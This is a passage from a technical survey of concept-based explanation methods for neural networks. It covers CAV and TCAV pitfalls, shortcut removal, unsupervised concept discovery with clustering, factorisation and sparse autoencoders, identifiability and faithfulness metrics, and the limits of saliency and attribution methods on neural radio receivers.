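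Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, although the scores looked plausible. Many agreed across layers, and the irregular signs tended to raise the melanoma logit, as a doctor would expect. The scores also looked similar with either set of negatives. A user who had checked only for statistical significance could easily have reported that the network uses these signs as a dermatologist would.

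### Stripes on the left

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. At layer 4d of GoogLeNet, a CAV has 528 numbers for each of the 14 by 14 positions. The vector's length at a position is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers there. A position where the length is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms and draw them as a small map.

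Researchers made CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right, and tested them on a network that had learned the class "striped triangles on the left". The left-hand CAVs scored high, while the right-hand ones often didn't differ significantly from random CAVs. CAVs that depend on location can therefore be useful for testing whether a network treats a concept the same way everywhere in an image, but they mislead a user who thinks she is testing stripes in general.

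In the melanoma study, the maps for the clinical signs were strongest in the centre, where the photographs show the lesion. At earlier layers, the map for dark corners was strongest in the corners. Both patterns made sense, but the map for dark borders was strong only at the top. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the CAVs for all three shortcuts more accurate and gave significant scores at more layers. But the maps hardly changed, which suggests that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly.

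### The direction that detects and the direction that changes

Even with clean examples, a classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the concept. Pahde and colleagues prefer to use this difference for concept scores.

Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is the strength of a watermark plus the brightness of the picture, and the second is the brightness alone. The best watermark detector subtracts the second from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). But adding a watermark changes only the first number, so the activation moves along (1, 0). A sensitivity measured along (1, −1) therefore combines the effect of adding a watermark with the effect of darkening the picture.

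Pahde and colleagues call their alternative a pattern CAV. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) give the formula as

*v* = cov(*a*, *q*) / var(*q*)

where *a* is the activation and *q* is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the rest. If a share *p* of the pictures has the concept, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two average activations, and the variance of *q* is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing them leaves the difference of the averages. In the watermark example this gives (1, 0), as long as the pictures with and without the watermark are equally bright on average. If the watermarked ones are brighter, the pattern CAV picks up brightness too, so it still needs balanced examples.

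Both kinds of vector assume that one direction can represent the concept. This assumption fails if, for example, striped pictures have an activation of either −2 or 2 while plain ones are close to 0. No single threshold separates the striped pictures from the plain ones, and if the two striped groups are equally large, the difference of the averages is close to zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions for such cases. Wenkmann and Garreau explain that these use a classifier with a curved boundary, which can enclose several separate groups.

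With the more flexible boundary, no single direction represents the concept everywhere, so the simple directional derivative can't be used unchanged. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, computing time also grew with the square of the number of random pictures, whereas for CAVs it grew in proportion to that number. The user still has to supply labelled examples that isolate the concept.

### Do the layers agree?

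A TCAV score belongs to one layer, but users usually want to know about the whole network. For two CAVs to mean the same thing at different layers, adding the first to the earlier activation should have the same effect as adding the second to the later one:

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

where *f* is the calculation between the layers. This has to hold for every picture, and a single ReLU already breaks it. With *v*₁ = 1, an input of 2 rises to 3, and so does the output. An input of −2 rises to −1, and the output stays at 0. No fixed *v*₂ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues proved for smooth functions that the equation can hold only if *f* is a linear function plus one that repeats exactly along *v*₁, which a trained network is unlikely to be. They also searched for the best possible *v*₂ in an ImageNet network, and some error always remained.

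The vectors can differ and still give scores that agree in direction. To measure this, the researchers checked whether each layer's score was above or below the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side, 0.5 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the ImageNet network, so on average more than 90% of layers fell on the majority side. But 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 14% in ImageNet, scored 0.5 or less. A user who tests only one layer has a fair chance of missing such a disagreement.

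The accuracy of the CAV classifier doesn't show which layer to trust. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, though the shape classifiers were over 93% accurate at every layer. The ruler in the melanoma pictures also had contradictory scores at two layers, though their classifiers differed in accuracy by less than 1%. The layers may represent different aspects of a concept, so each score can be correct for its own layer. In that case, it is better to report the disagreement than to pick the layer that gives the expected answer.

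### Removing the concept from the network

A more demanding test is to use the CAV to repair a network. If the CAV captures a shortcut that the network relies on, making the network insensitive to that direction should improve its answers on pictures where the shortcut fails.

Delzer and Bender tested two such repairs. The first, P-ClArC, inserts a step after the chosen layer:

*a′* = *a* − (*v* · *a*) *v* + (*v* · *z*) *v*

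Here *v* is the CAV scaled to length one, and *z* is the average activation of pictures without the shortcut. The step replaces each picture's component along the CAV with the same component for every picture.

How well the repair works depends on which direction is removed. In the example with brightness, adding a watermark changes the activation by (1, 0). Removing the component along (1, 0) eliminates this change completely, but removing the component along the detector's direction, (1, −1), leaves a difference of (0.5, 0.5), so later layers can still detect the watermark.

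The second repair, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the CAV. It can target individual classes, whereas P-ClArC removes the CAV direction for every class, even if that direction is a legitimate clue for some.

Delzer and Bender applied both to networks with strong shortcuts. Most of their data sets had only 800 training images, with as few as eight from each group in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. They measured accuracy separately for each class with and without the shortcut and averaged the four results. The table shows results for five of their nine data sets, with CAVs based on the true shortcut labels. The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a competing method that doesn't use CAVs.

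| Task | Shortcut | Before repair | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Watermark opacity | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

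P-ClArC improved the average in all nine data sets, and RR-ClArC improved it in all but a second version of the tissue task, where its accuracy fell slightly. The gains were large for brightness and colour but small for gender, which depends on many features of a face.

CAVs can therefore help repair a network, at least when the shortcut is simple. But some of the improvement may have come from other steps, because the researchers also trained the repaired networks further and used group labels to choose the best version. Repeating the procedure with a random direction would show how much the CAV contributes.

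CFKD edits pictures until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too, and if it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data. CFKD, which Bender helped invent, had the highest accuracy on six of the nine data sets. The teacher in these tests was another network, trained on data without the shortcut, and CFKD's lead may be smaller with a less reliable teacher.

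The CAV repairs instead require someone to know the shortcut and label which pictures contain it. Delzer and Bender also tried to get these labels automatically by grouping similar saliency maps, but the groups weren't good enough in four of the nine data sets, including both where gender was the shortcut. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with automatic labels reached only 68.8%, worse than no repair. The researchers also compared pictures within a single class when computing the CAV, because otherwise a watermark that appears mostly on smiling faces would give a vector for smiling as well.

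### A checklist

A user can run these checks before she reports a concept score. Each one depends on examples that a person can label.

| Check | What to do | What a person has to label |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Redraw the random pictures and compare the vectors and the scores | Pictures with the concept |
| Accuracy | Test the classifier on new pictures | New pictures with and without the concept |
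| Entanglement | Compare the CAV with those of related and opposite concepts | Examples of those concepts too |
| Location | Map the CAV's length at each position, then flip or move the examples | Where the concept should appear |
| Layers | Repeat the test at several layers and report contradictions | The same pictures as for the first two checks |
| Use | Add or remove the concept in real pictures and rerun the network | Whether the edit changed only the concept |

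## Finding concepts without labelled examples

The checks in the last section all need labelled examples, so users can only test concepts they have already thought of. In concept discovery, software first searches a layer's activations for directions or groups, and a person then looks at the results. Does this still require someone who knows the concepts?

### Clusters of image pieces

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which cuts up photographs of one class and groups the pieces that produce similar activations. For each class, they divided each of 50 photographs three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. They resized every segment to the input size of Inception v3 and recorded its activation at a late layer. They then sorted the activations into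 25 groups using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They kept the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group, discarded groups that came from only a few photographs, and calculated a TCAV score for each remaining group, using its segments as the positive examples.

The output at this stage is a set of scored groups of image pieces. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) points out that the groups have no labels, so a person has to inspect them.

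This order can reveal things a TCAV user would miss. For the class "basketball", the most important group showed players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 training photographs of the class and found a jersey in 48.

People found the groups harder to name than to recognise. The researchers showed 30 people sets of six segments, one of which came from elsewhere, and they picked it out 99% of the time. In another test, where people described a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". That difference matters for understanding what the network responds to, because a network that relies on faces would fail on a person seen from behind.

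People also have to decide which groups belong together. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't say whether the network represents them differently or whether the clustering had split one concept. They tested the method only on images, where they note that inputs are simple to group into meaningful units.

### Non-negative parts

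K-means puts each segment in exactly one group, although a piece of a photograph can show both fur and grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe each activation as a sum of parts instead:

*a* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *cᵣvᵣ*

Here *a* is the activation of one image crop, the *v*s are concept directions shared by all the crops, and the *c*s are the strengths of those concepts in this crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation searches for the directions and strengths that reproduce all the activations with the smallest squared error, using no negative numbers. This restriction suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative either.

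The software displays the crops with the highest strength for each direction, and a person tries to identify the concept from them. If she can't, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that direction is strongest and factors their activations again at an earlier layer.

To measure each concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation and record how much the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of that variation that remains when only its own strength varies, averaged over the possible values of the other strengths. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people clearing snow.

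Fel and colleagues also ran the direct test of usefulness mentioned earlier, in which people study explanations and then predict the network's answers on new images. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions.

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 94% |
| Leaves | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 60% | 54% | 52% |

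The result for huskies is among the best for any explanation in these studies. On leaves, SmoothGrad scored 85%, almost as high as CRAFT. On foxes, a set chosen to represent complex failures, no method did better than giving no explanation. Discovered concepts seem to help most when people can easily see what the crops have in common.

### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results. The set of directions, called the dictionary, can contain far more directions than there are numbers in an activation, so rare concepts can have their own directions.

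The analyst again looks at the inputs with the highest strengths for each direction and names it, or has another model do so. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) first extracts the concepts and then names them. Software can do the naming with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. Lee and colleagues describe a version that takes the images with the strongest response, compares them with 20,000 common English words and picks the closest match, even when none of the words fits.

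### Different concepts, same activations

In both CRAFT and sparse autoencoders, the software has to find the directions and the strengths together, and this leaves more than one answer. Write the directions as the columns of a table *V* and the strengths as a list *c*, so that *a* = *Vc*. For any invertible table *A*,

(*VA*⁻¹)(*Ac*) = *V*(*A*⁻¹*A*)*c* = *Vc* = *a*

The new directions *VA*⁻¹ with the new strengths *Ac* reproduce every activation exactly as well as the old ones.

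The activation (2, 1) has strengths of 2 and 1 along the axis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the activation's strengths along these are 2.12 and −0.71. Multiplying each rotated direction by its strength gives contributions of (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which still add up to (2, 1). If the axis directions stood for stripes and grass, each rotated direction would be a mixture of the two.

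A rule against negative strengths excludes the turned solution, because one of its strengths is −0.71. But it doesn't exclude the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which give (2, 1) with strengths of 1 and 1. These directions have no negative components, so they also satisfy CRAFT's stricter condition. They also give the activations (3, 1) and (3, 2) with non-negative strengths.

More data may rule out all but one pair of directions. If one picture has the activation (0, 2), the pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) fails because it needs strengths of −2 and 2, and strengths can't be negative. If another picture has (3, 0), the axis directions are the only non-negative pair left, apart from order and scale. Each of these two pictures contains one concept without the other. Real collections may have no such pictures, since zebra stripes, for example, rarely appear without fur. Fel and colleagues acknowledge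 that their factorisation is generally not unique.

The choice of directions can change the explanation, even when both explanations describe the same network correctly. Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, −1). With the axis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sensitivity to the second concept is −1, so the user would report that this concept lowers the logit. With (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sensitivity is 1 − 1 = 0, so she would report that the second concept has no effect.

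*FACE* (2025) calls unsupervised discovery fundamentally ill-posed without further assumptions, and also requires the reconstructed activations to lead to the same predictions as the originals. This helps when the reconstruction is imperfect, because it favours errors that don't affect the output. But it can't distinguish between two solutions that both reconstruct the activations exactly, because identical activations give identical predictions.

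Sparsity is another such assumption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how far it determines which directions are found in practice by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 directions for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the directions were shared between runs. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

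*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account of the directions that don't recur. The directions that did recur carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while each unstable one had little effect by itself. In an artificial model with known features, the autoencoders repeatedly found the same low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane, but chose different directions within it. As in the 45-degree problem, an analyst could reliably identify the plane but could not reliably claim that one particular direction in it is a concept.

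### When the answer is unique

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out which assumptions are enough. They suppose that a known number of components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generated each image, and that the layer's activation is an invertible linear mixture of them. Four methods are guaranteed to recover all the components, up to order and scale, under different conditions:

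| Method | What must be true of the components |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | They are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts, and lie along perpendicular directions in the layer |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | They are statistically independent, and at most one follows a normal distribution |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | In each image, small changes to different components affect different pixels |
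| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Their effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and the relative sizes of these effects differ between images |

The same rotation explains the exception for normal distributions. If two independent components follow normal distributions with the same spread, a plot of their values is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves its shape unchanged, and the new components are also independent, so the original pair cannot be identified from the data.

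DMA and IMA avoid this by using the pixels as well as the activations. The gradient of a concept's strength with respect to the pixels is a saliency map for that concept. DMA searches for directions whose saliency maps don't overlap. This works even if the components are correlated, as long as the network doesn't respond to pixel changes that none of the components could cause. The paper's example of why IMA needs its extra condition is a sky divided into left and right halves. If both halves always affect the pixels in the same way, a division into upper and lower halves may fit equally well.

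Leemann and colleagues tested the theory on artificial pictures whose components they knew. In one set, three bars changed colour and a fourth moved, so each component affected its own pixels, with effects of equal size. DMA recovered the components perfectly and IMA failed. In another set, a single bar changed its colour, width and position, so the effects overlapped, and only IMA recovered them.

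Recovery was far less complete with trained networks. The researchers used artificial scenes with six properties, such as floor colour and object size, and made pairs of them correlated. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means every discovered direction predicts exactly one property. DMA had the best score in 11 of 12 combinations of network and correlated pair, but those scores ranged only from 0.51 to 0.75. On a classifier, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA scored 0.37 when the properties were uncorrelated. When they were correlated, DMA did better than ICA, with scores between 0.39 and 0.44.

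The user therefore has to know something about the concepts before she can choose a method. Leemann and colleagues recommend ICA if there is evidence that the components are independent, and suggest that DMA is particularly suitable for images. She has to judge how the data were generated, which is less demanding than supplying labelled examples, but she can't determine this from the activations. The researchers also admit that most real data don't strictly satisfy the conditions for DMA or IMA.

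Work on sparse dictionaries has also produced conditions for recovering concepts. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires that each input contain only a limited number of concepts, that the concepts' directions be nearly perpendicular, and that there be at least as many inputs as concepts, but it doesn't assume that the number of concepts is known. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery only when concepts are so rare that almost no input contains two, whereas a photograph of a zebra on grass contains several. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether the dictionaries learned in practice meet such conditions, and argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find the solutions covered by the theory.

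### A unique direction may have no name

Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the recovered direction corresponds to a factor that varied in the process that generated the data, and people may have no word for that factor.

For example, a camera's sensor might add a faint fixed pattern whose strength varies independently of everything in the scene. ICA could isolate this pattern, but someone looking at the photographs where it is strongest might see a harbour, a dog and a plate of food, and have no idea what the images have in common. They could find out from the camera's records, but only if they suspected the camera. Otherwise, they would have a reproducible number that is possibly important to the output, without knowing what it measures.

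The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that discovered visual concepts are often abstract and hard to put into words. It also says that discovery is attractive in medicine because expert labels are expensive. But the experts whose labelling work the method was meant to avoid are also the people best able to name the concepts it finds.

In their test on bird photographs, Leemann and colleagues could name one of the directions they discovered because the photographs were already labelled. The pictures at one end showed white birds and those at the other end black ones, and the strengths correlated with the label "primary color: white". They used the labels only to name the direction and check that name, not to find it.

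### Do the concepts add up to the network's answer?

Even a set of clearly recognisable concepts may be a poor description of the calculation. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, tested whether the output can be recovered from what the user sees. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), takes a concept's strength in the picture, multiplies it by the importance that the method assigned to it, and adds the products:

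estimated logit = Σ (strength × importance)

They do this for every class and compare the estimates with the network's real logits and probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the estimates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the measure with a randomisation test like the one for saliency maps. When they used the network's own final weights as the concepts and importances, the error was 0. Random importances raised the error to 0.862, and using random directions as well raised it to 0.883. An older measure still gave a perfect score with random importances, because its calculation doesn't include them.

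They then applied seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, to a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs of objects into the Caltech-101 classes. The rank correlation in the table compares the order of the classes in the estimate with their order in the network's output.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Rank correlation | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse dictionary | 0.195 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
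| HU-MCD | Subspaces, from segmented images | 0.384 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Subspaces | 0.426 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Non-negative parts | 0.628 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Non-negative parts, repeated at earlier layers | 0.878 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Vectors trained to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's probability error is almost as large as that of random concepts, although its top class usually agreed with the network's. This comparison may be partly unfair to CRAFT. A Sobol index is a share of variation and has no sign, so it wasn't meant to be a weight in a sum, and estimates on the wrong scale can pick the right class but give badly wrong probabilities. Kumar and Ahuja would reply that a user has to combine strengths and importances somehow, and that a simple sum is the most basic way to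 do it. The rank correlations don't depend on scale, and they are low for every method, including the sparse autoencoder.

They suggest that the errors also arise because most of the methods find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class. The concepts for "zebra" then have to give a sensible zebra logit for a picture of a chair, even though no pictures of chairs were used to find them. This matters more to a user who wants to know why the network preferred "zebra" to "horse" than to one who only wants to understand the zebra logit for pictures of zebras.

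As the number of concepts increased, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. In a separate task of estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average. All these results concern the final layer, where the network's calculation is a weighted sum. SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, so it can't test the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds there.

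### From concepts back to saliency maps

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) combine concepts with saliency maps to show what a network responded to and where. Their method names each concept before finding its direction, although they call the discovery of concepts fully automatic. GPT-4o, a language model, proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears". GroundedSAM, a model that finds regions matching a phrase, then marks these attributes in the photographs. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and whose regions cover enough of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

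The rest uses familiar parts. For each concept, ConEx takes 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts, and subtracts the average activations to get a CAV. Because the negatives are other concepts, this resembles a relative CAV. It averages the CAV over the positions in the layer to get one weight per channel, and applies these weights to a new photograph's activation. The result is a map *M* of where the concept appears. A map *R*, made with LRP using the channels that support the concept, shows which positions contributed to the class score. The concept's saliency map is their product:

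concept map = *M* × *R*

A position with a concept strength of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1 scores 0.09, so a clearly visible beak stays dark on the map if the class score hardly depends on it. To combine the maps for several concepts, ConEx blanks out each concept's region and measures the relative fall in the class probability. If blanking out the "yellow beak" region lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, that concept's map gets a weight of 0.25.

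Elisha and colleagues compared the combined map with other saliency methods by revealing or covering the highest-scoring pixels first. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 for revealing, where higher is better, and 8.5 for covering, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7, and the strongest competitor scored 58.0 and 9.5. ConEx's lead over that competitor is small, and some of it may come from how the network responds to the altered pictures, since the test doesn't retrain the network on them.

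A study with 58 participants provides stronger evidence. Each person saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. ConEx had an advantage because each of its concepts began as a phrase that people would understand.

The same order limits which concepts the method can find. A hospital tag on an X-ray would get a CAV only if GPT-4o listed it as an attribute of the class and GroundedSAM could locate it. Including it would also count against the coverage requirement, because the tag lies outside the bones.

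## Deciding whether a network has what the methods need

Saliency maps and CAVs require derivatives, which any network trained by backpropagation has, including DeepRx. *Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (Tuononen, Penttinen and Hautamäki, 2025) uses second derivatives of DeepRx's training loss to estimate which training examples influenced its predictions. The paper nevertheless argues that most standard interpretability methods are ineffective on such a network because its inputs are "non-semantic", meaning that each received value mixes the transmitted data with noise, fading and interference.

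The derivatives are as correct for a radio receiver as for a zebra classifier, but a person may not be able to say what they mean. It is easy to overlook how much the viewer contributes when interpreting results for photographs. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV only on image classifiers and left audio, video and other sequences to future work. The table lists what a user needs to interpret a result. The receiver is the version of DeepRx in Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*. It processes blocks of 192 subcarriers by 14 time slots, with 16 possible points per symbol.

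| Requirement | Which method needs it | Zebra classifier | Neural receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output worth explaining | Both | The zebra logit | Thousands of soft bits, each for a bit that the simulator drew at random |
| Input positions a person can read | Saliency maps | Flank, mane, grass | Pilot cells have a known role, but data cells look like speckle |
| A baseline that means "absent" | Integrated gradients | A black image, with some reservations | Zero has a different meaning in each part of the input |
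| Examples with and without the concept | CAVs | Striped and plain pictures | Available for interference, but every signal has some SNR |
| A person who can judge the result | Both | Anyone who knows zebras | A radio engineer, who has to rely on theory rather than sight |

### Ten thousand outputs

Each cell of the grid contains a complex number, which the network receives as a real and an imaginary part. With one antenna, and leaving the pilots aside, the counts are

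inputs: 192 × 14 × 2 = 5,376

outputs: 192 × 14 × 4 = 10,752

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, so here it has 5,376 × 10,752 entries, or about 58 million. The actual network has ten inputs and eight outputs per cell, although only four of the outputs are used with 16 points, so its full Jacobian is ten times as large.

A large Jacobian isn't a problem by itself. GoogLeNet's has 1,000 rows of 150,528 entries, about 151 million in total. But someone with a photograph of a zebra needs only the row for "zebra", and perhaps the one for "horse", and can find them by class name. Each row of the receiver's Jacobian is a saliency map for one bit. A half-millisecond block has 10,752 of these maps, so looking at each for one second would take about three hours.

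A single soft bit has an exact meaning, since it gives the odds that one particular bit was a 1. But it can be hard to find a reason to explain that bit rather than another. Its position might be a reason, for example if the receiver made an error in a cell far from any pilot. Without such a reason, an engineer may be tempted to add up all the soft bits and differentiate the total.

The total of the soft bits is a poor choice because the way it changes with reception depends on the data sent. Suppose a positive soft bit means 1 and better reception makes every soft bit 10% larger in size. If the transmitter sent 1, 1, 1, 0 and the soft bits were 3, 3, 3 and −3, the total rises from 6 to 6.6. If it sent 0, 0, 0, 1, the total falls from −6 to −6.6, and if it sent 1, 0, 1, 0, the total stays at 0. In a block of 10,752 random bits, the numbers of ones and zeros typically differ by about a hundred,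 so nearly all of the effect cancels. Reversing the signs for the transmitted zeros before adding would prevent this, but the map would then explain a different quantity, the receiver's overall confidence in the correct bits.

Even the soft bit at one fixed position can respond in opposite ways to the same shift. In the usual arrangement of 16 points, the horizontal positions are −3, −1, 1 and 3. One bit encodes which side of the axis the point is on, and another whether it is an inner or an outer point. A shift to the right moves a symbol at 2 towards the outer point at 3, but moves a symbol at −2 towards the inner point at −1. The sign of the inner-or-outer bit's derivative therefore depends on what the transmitter sent for the other bit.

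TCAV scores have a similar weakness. If cleaner reception makes every soft bit more confident, a small step towards cleaner reception raises the soft bit for a transmitted 1 and lowers it for a transmitted 0. Over random blocks, the score for a given bit position is then about 0.5, which counts as no effect in the usual significance test. Using only the blocks in which the transmitter sent a 1 at that position would give a score close to 1. In an image classifier, the class label makes this selection automatically, for example by picking out the zebra images, but with a receiver the user has to know to make it.

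### A receiver with one pilot

A receiver much simpler than DeepRx shows what can go wrong at the input. Suppose that the channel has the same effect on a pilot *p* and a data symbol *x*, and that there is no noise. If *y*ₚ and *y* are the values that arrive, the channel is *y*ₚ/*p*, and dividing *y* by it gives the estimate

*x̂* = *p* × *y* / *y*ₚ

This is an idealised illustration, and the neural network computes something far more complicated. With *p* = 1, the derivatives are

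∂*x̂*/∂*y* = 1/*y*ₚ and ∂*x̂*/∂*y*ₚ = −*y*/*y*ₚ²

If both received values are 0.5, the estimate is 1 and the derivatives are 2 and −2. If both are 0.1, the estimate is still 1 but the derivatives are 10 and −10. A saliency map for the weaker signal would be five times as bright, although the receiver did the same calculation.

The brighter map is correct, because an error of 0.05 in *y* shifts the estimate by 0.1 when the channel is strong and by 0.5 when it is weak. An engineer would recognise this as noise amplification, but someone who reads brightness as importance, as people do with photographs, could easily conclude that the receiver relied more on these two values when the signal was weak.

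Phase causes more trouble because a radio channel usually rotates the received points by an angle that depends on the exact path length. At 4 GHz, a change of less than four centimetres is enough to rotate them by 180 degrees. The pilot and the data rotate by the same angle, so the rotation cancels in the estimate, but the gradient rotates with the signal. The table shows the gradient of the estimate's real part with respect to the real and imaginary parts of *y*.

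| Rotation by the channel | *y* and *y*ₚ | Estimate | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 90° | 0.5*i* | 1 | (0, 2) |
| 180° | −0.5 | 1 | (−2, 0) |
| 270° | −0.5*i* | 1 | (0, −2) |
| **Average** | | **1** | **(0, 0)** |

The average over all angles is also zero. Signed maps averaged over thousands of blocks would therefore be close to zero, even though the estimate depends strongly on *y* in every block. Averaging the lengths of the gradients instead would give 2, so dropping the sign helps here, as it often does with photographs.

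A concept direction can have the same problem at any layer whose activations still rotate with the signal. The derivative along a fixed direction would be positive for half of the angles and negative for the other half, so the TCAV score would again be about 0.5. Later layers may have removed the rotation, but the user would need to check that they have before trusting a score near 0.5.

### What counts as no signal

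Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and zero seems the obvious choice for a radio signal. In the one-pilot example it fails completely. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (*y*, *y*ₚ), both values shrink by the same factor *t*, so the estimate remains 1 all the way down. The derivative with respect to *y* is 1/(*t* × *y*ₚ), which grows without limit as *t* approaches zero. The score for *y* is

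*IG* = *y* × ∫₀¹ 1/(*t* × *y*ₚ) d*t* = ∫₀¹ 1/*t* d*t*

for equal values of *y* and *y*ₚ, and this integral is infinite. The pilot's score is minus infinity. Software would still return numbers, because it adds up a limited number of steps. With 20 steps the score for *y* is 3.6, with 300 it is 6.3 and with 1,000 it is 7.5, and the pilot gets the same score with a minus sign. The proof of completeness by Sundararajan and colleagues assumes that the output changes continuously, whereas this estimate is 0/0 at the baseline.

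A practical receiver doesn't divide by zero. The conventional receiver that Honkala and colleagues used for comparison adds the noise power *σ*² to the denominator. For one antenna and real numbers, its estimate is

*x̂* = *y*ₚ × *y* / (*y*ₚ² + *σ*²)

This estimate is zero at the baseline and the scores are finite, but the scores depend heavily on the noise power. When both received values are 0.5 and the noise power is 0.01, the estimate is 0.96 and the scores are 1.6 for the data and −0.7 for the pilot. Lowering the noise power to 0.0001 changes the estimate only to 1.00, but it changes the scores to 3.9 and −2.9. Both maps are complete. The scores differ so much because lower noise power makes the derivatives much larger near the baseline, which adds to the data's score and subtracts about as much from the pilot's.

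A neural receiver also has a finite output at zero, but zero means different things in different input arrays. In DeepRx's pilot array, zero means that the cell contains no pilot. In the received array, zero is a value that a real antenna would almost never deliver, because noise arrives even when nobody is transmitting. Setting all the inputs to zero therefore describes a perfectly silent block without pilots, which is unlike anything in the training data.

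The intermediate inputs are inconsistent as well. The rough channel estimate is the received pilot multiplied by the known pilot (or by its complex conjugate, if the pilot is complex). If the known pilot is 1 and the received value is 0.5, the estimate is 0.5. Halfway to the zero baseline, the known pilot is 0.5 and the received value is 0.25, so the estimate should be 0.125, but on the straight path it is 0.25. The plain gradient also treats the received values, the pilots and the channel estimates as if each could change without the others. Calculating the channel estimates inside the differentiated function would make them consistent, because a change in a received pilot would then change its channel estimate too.

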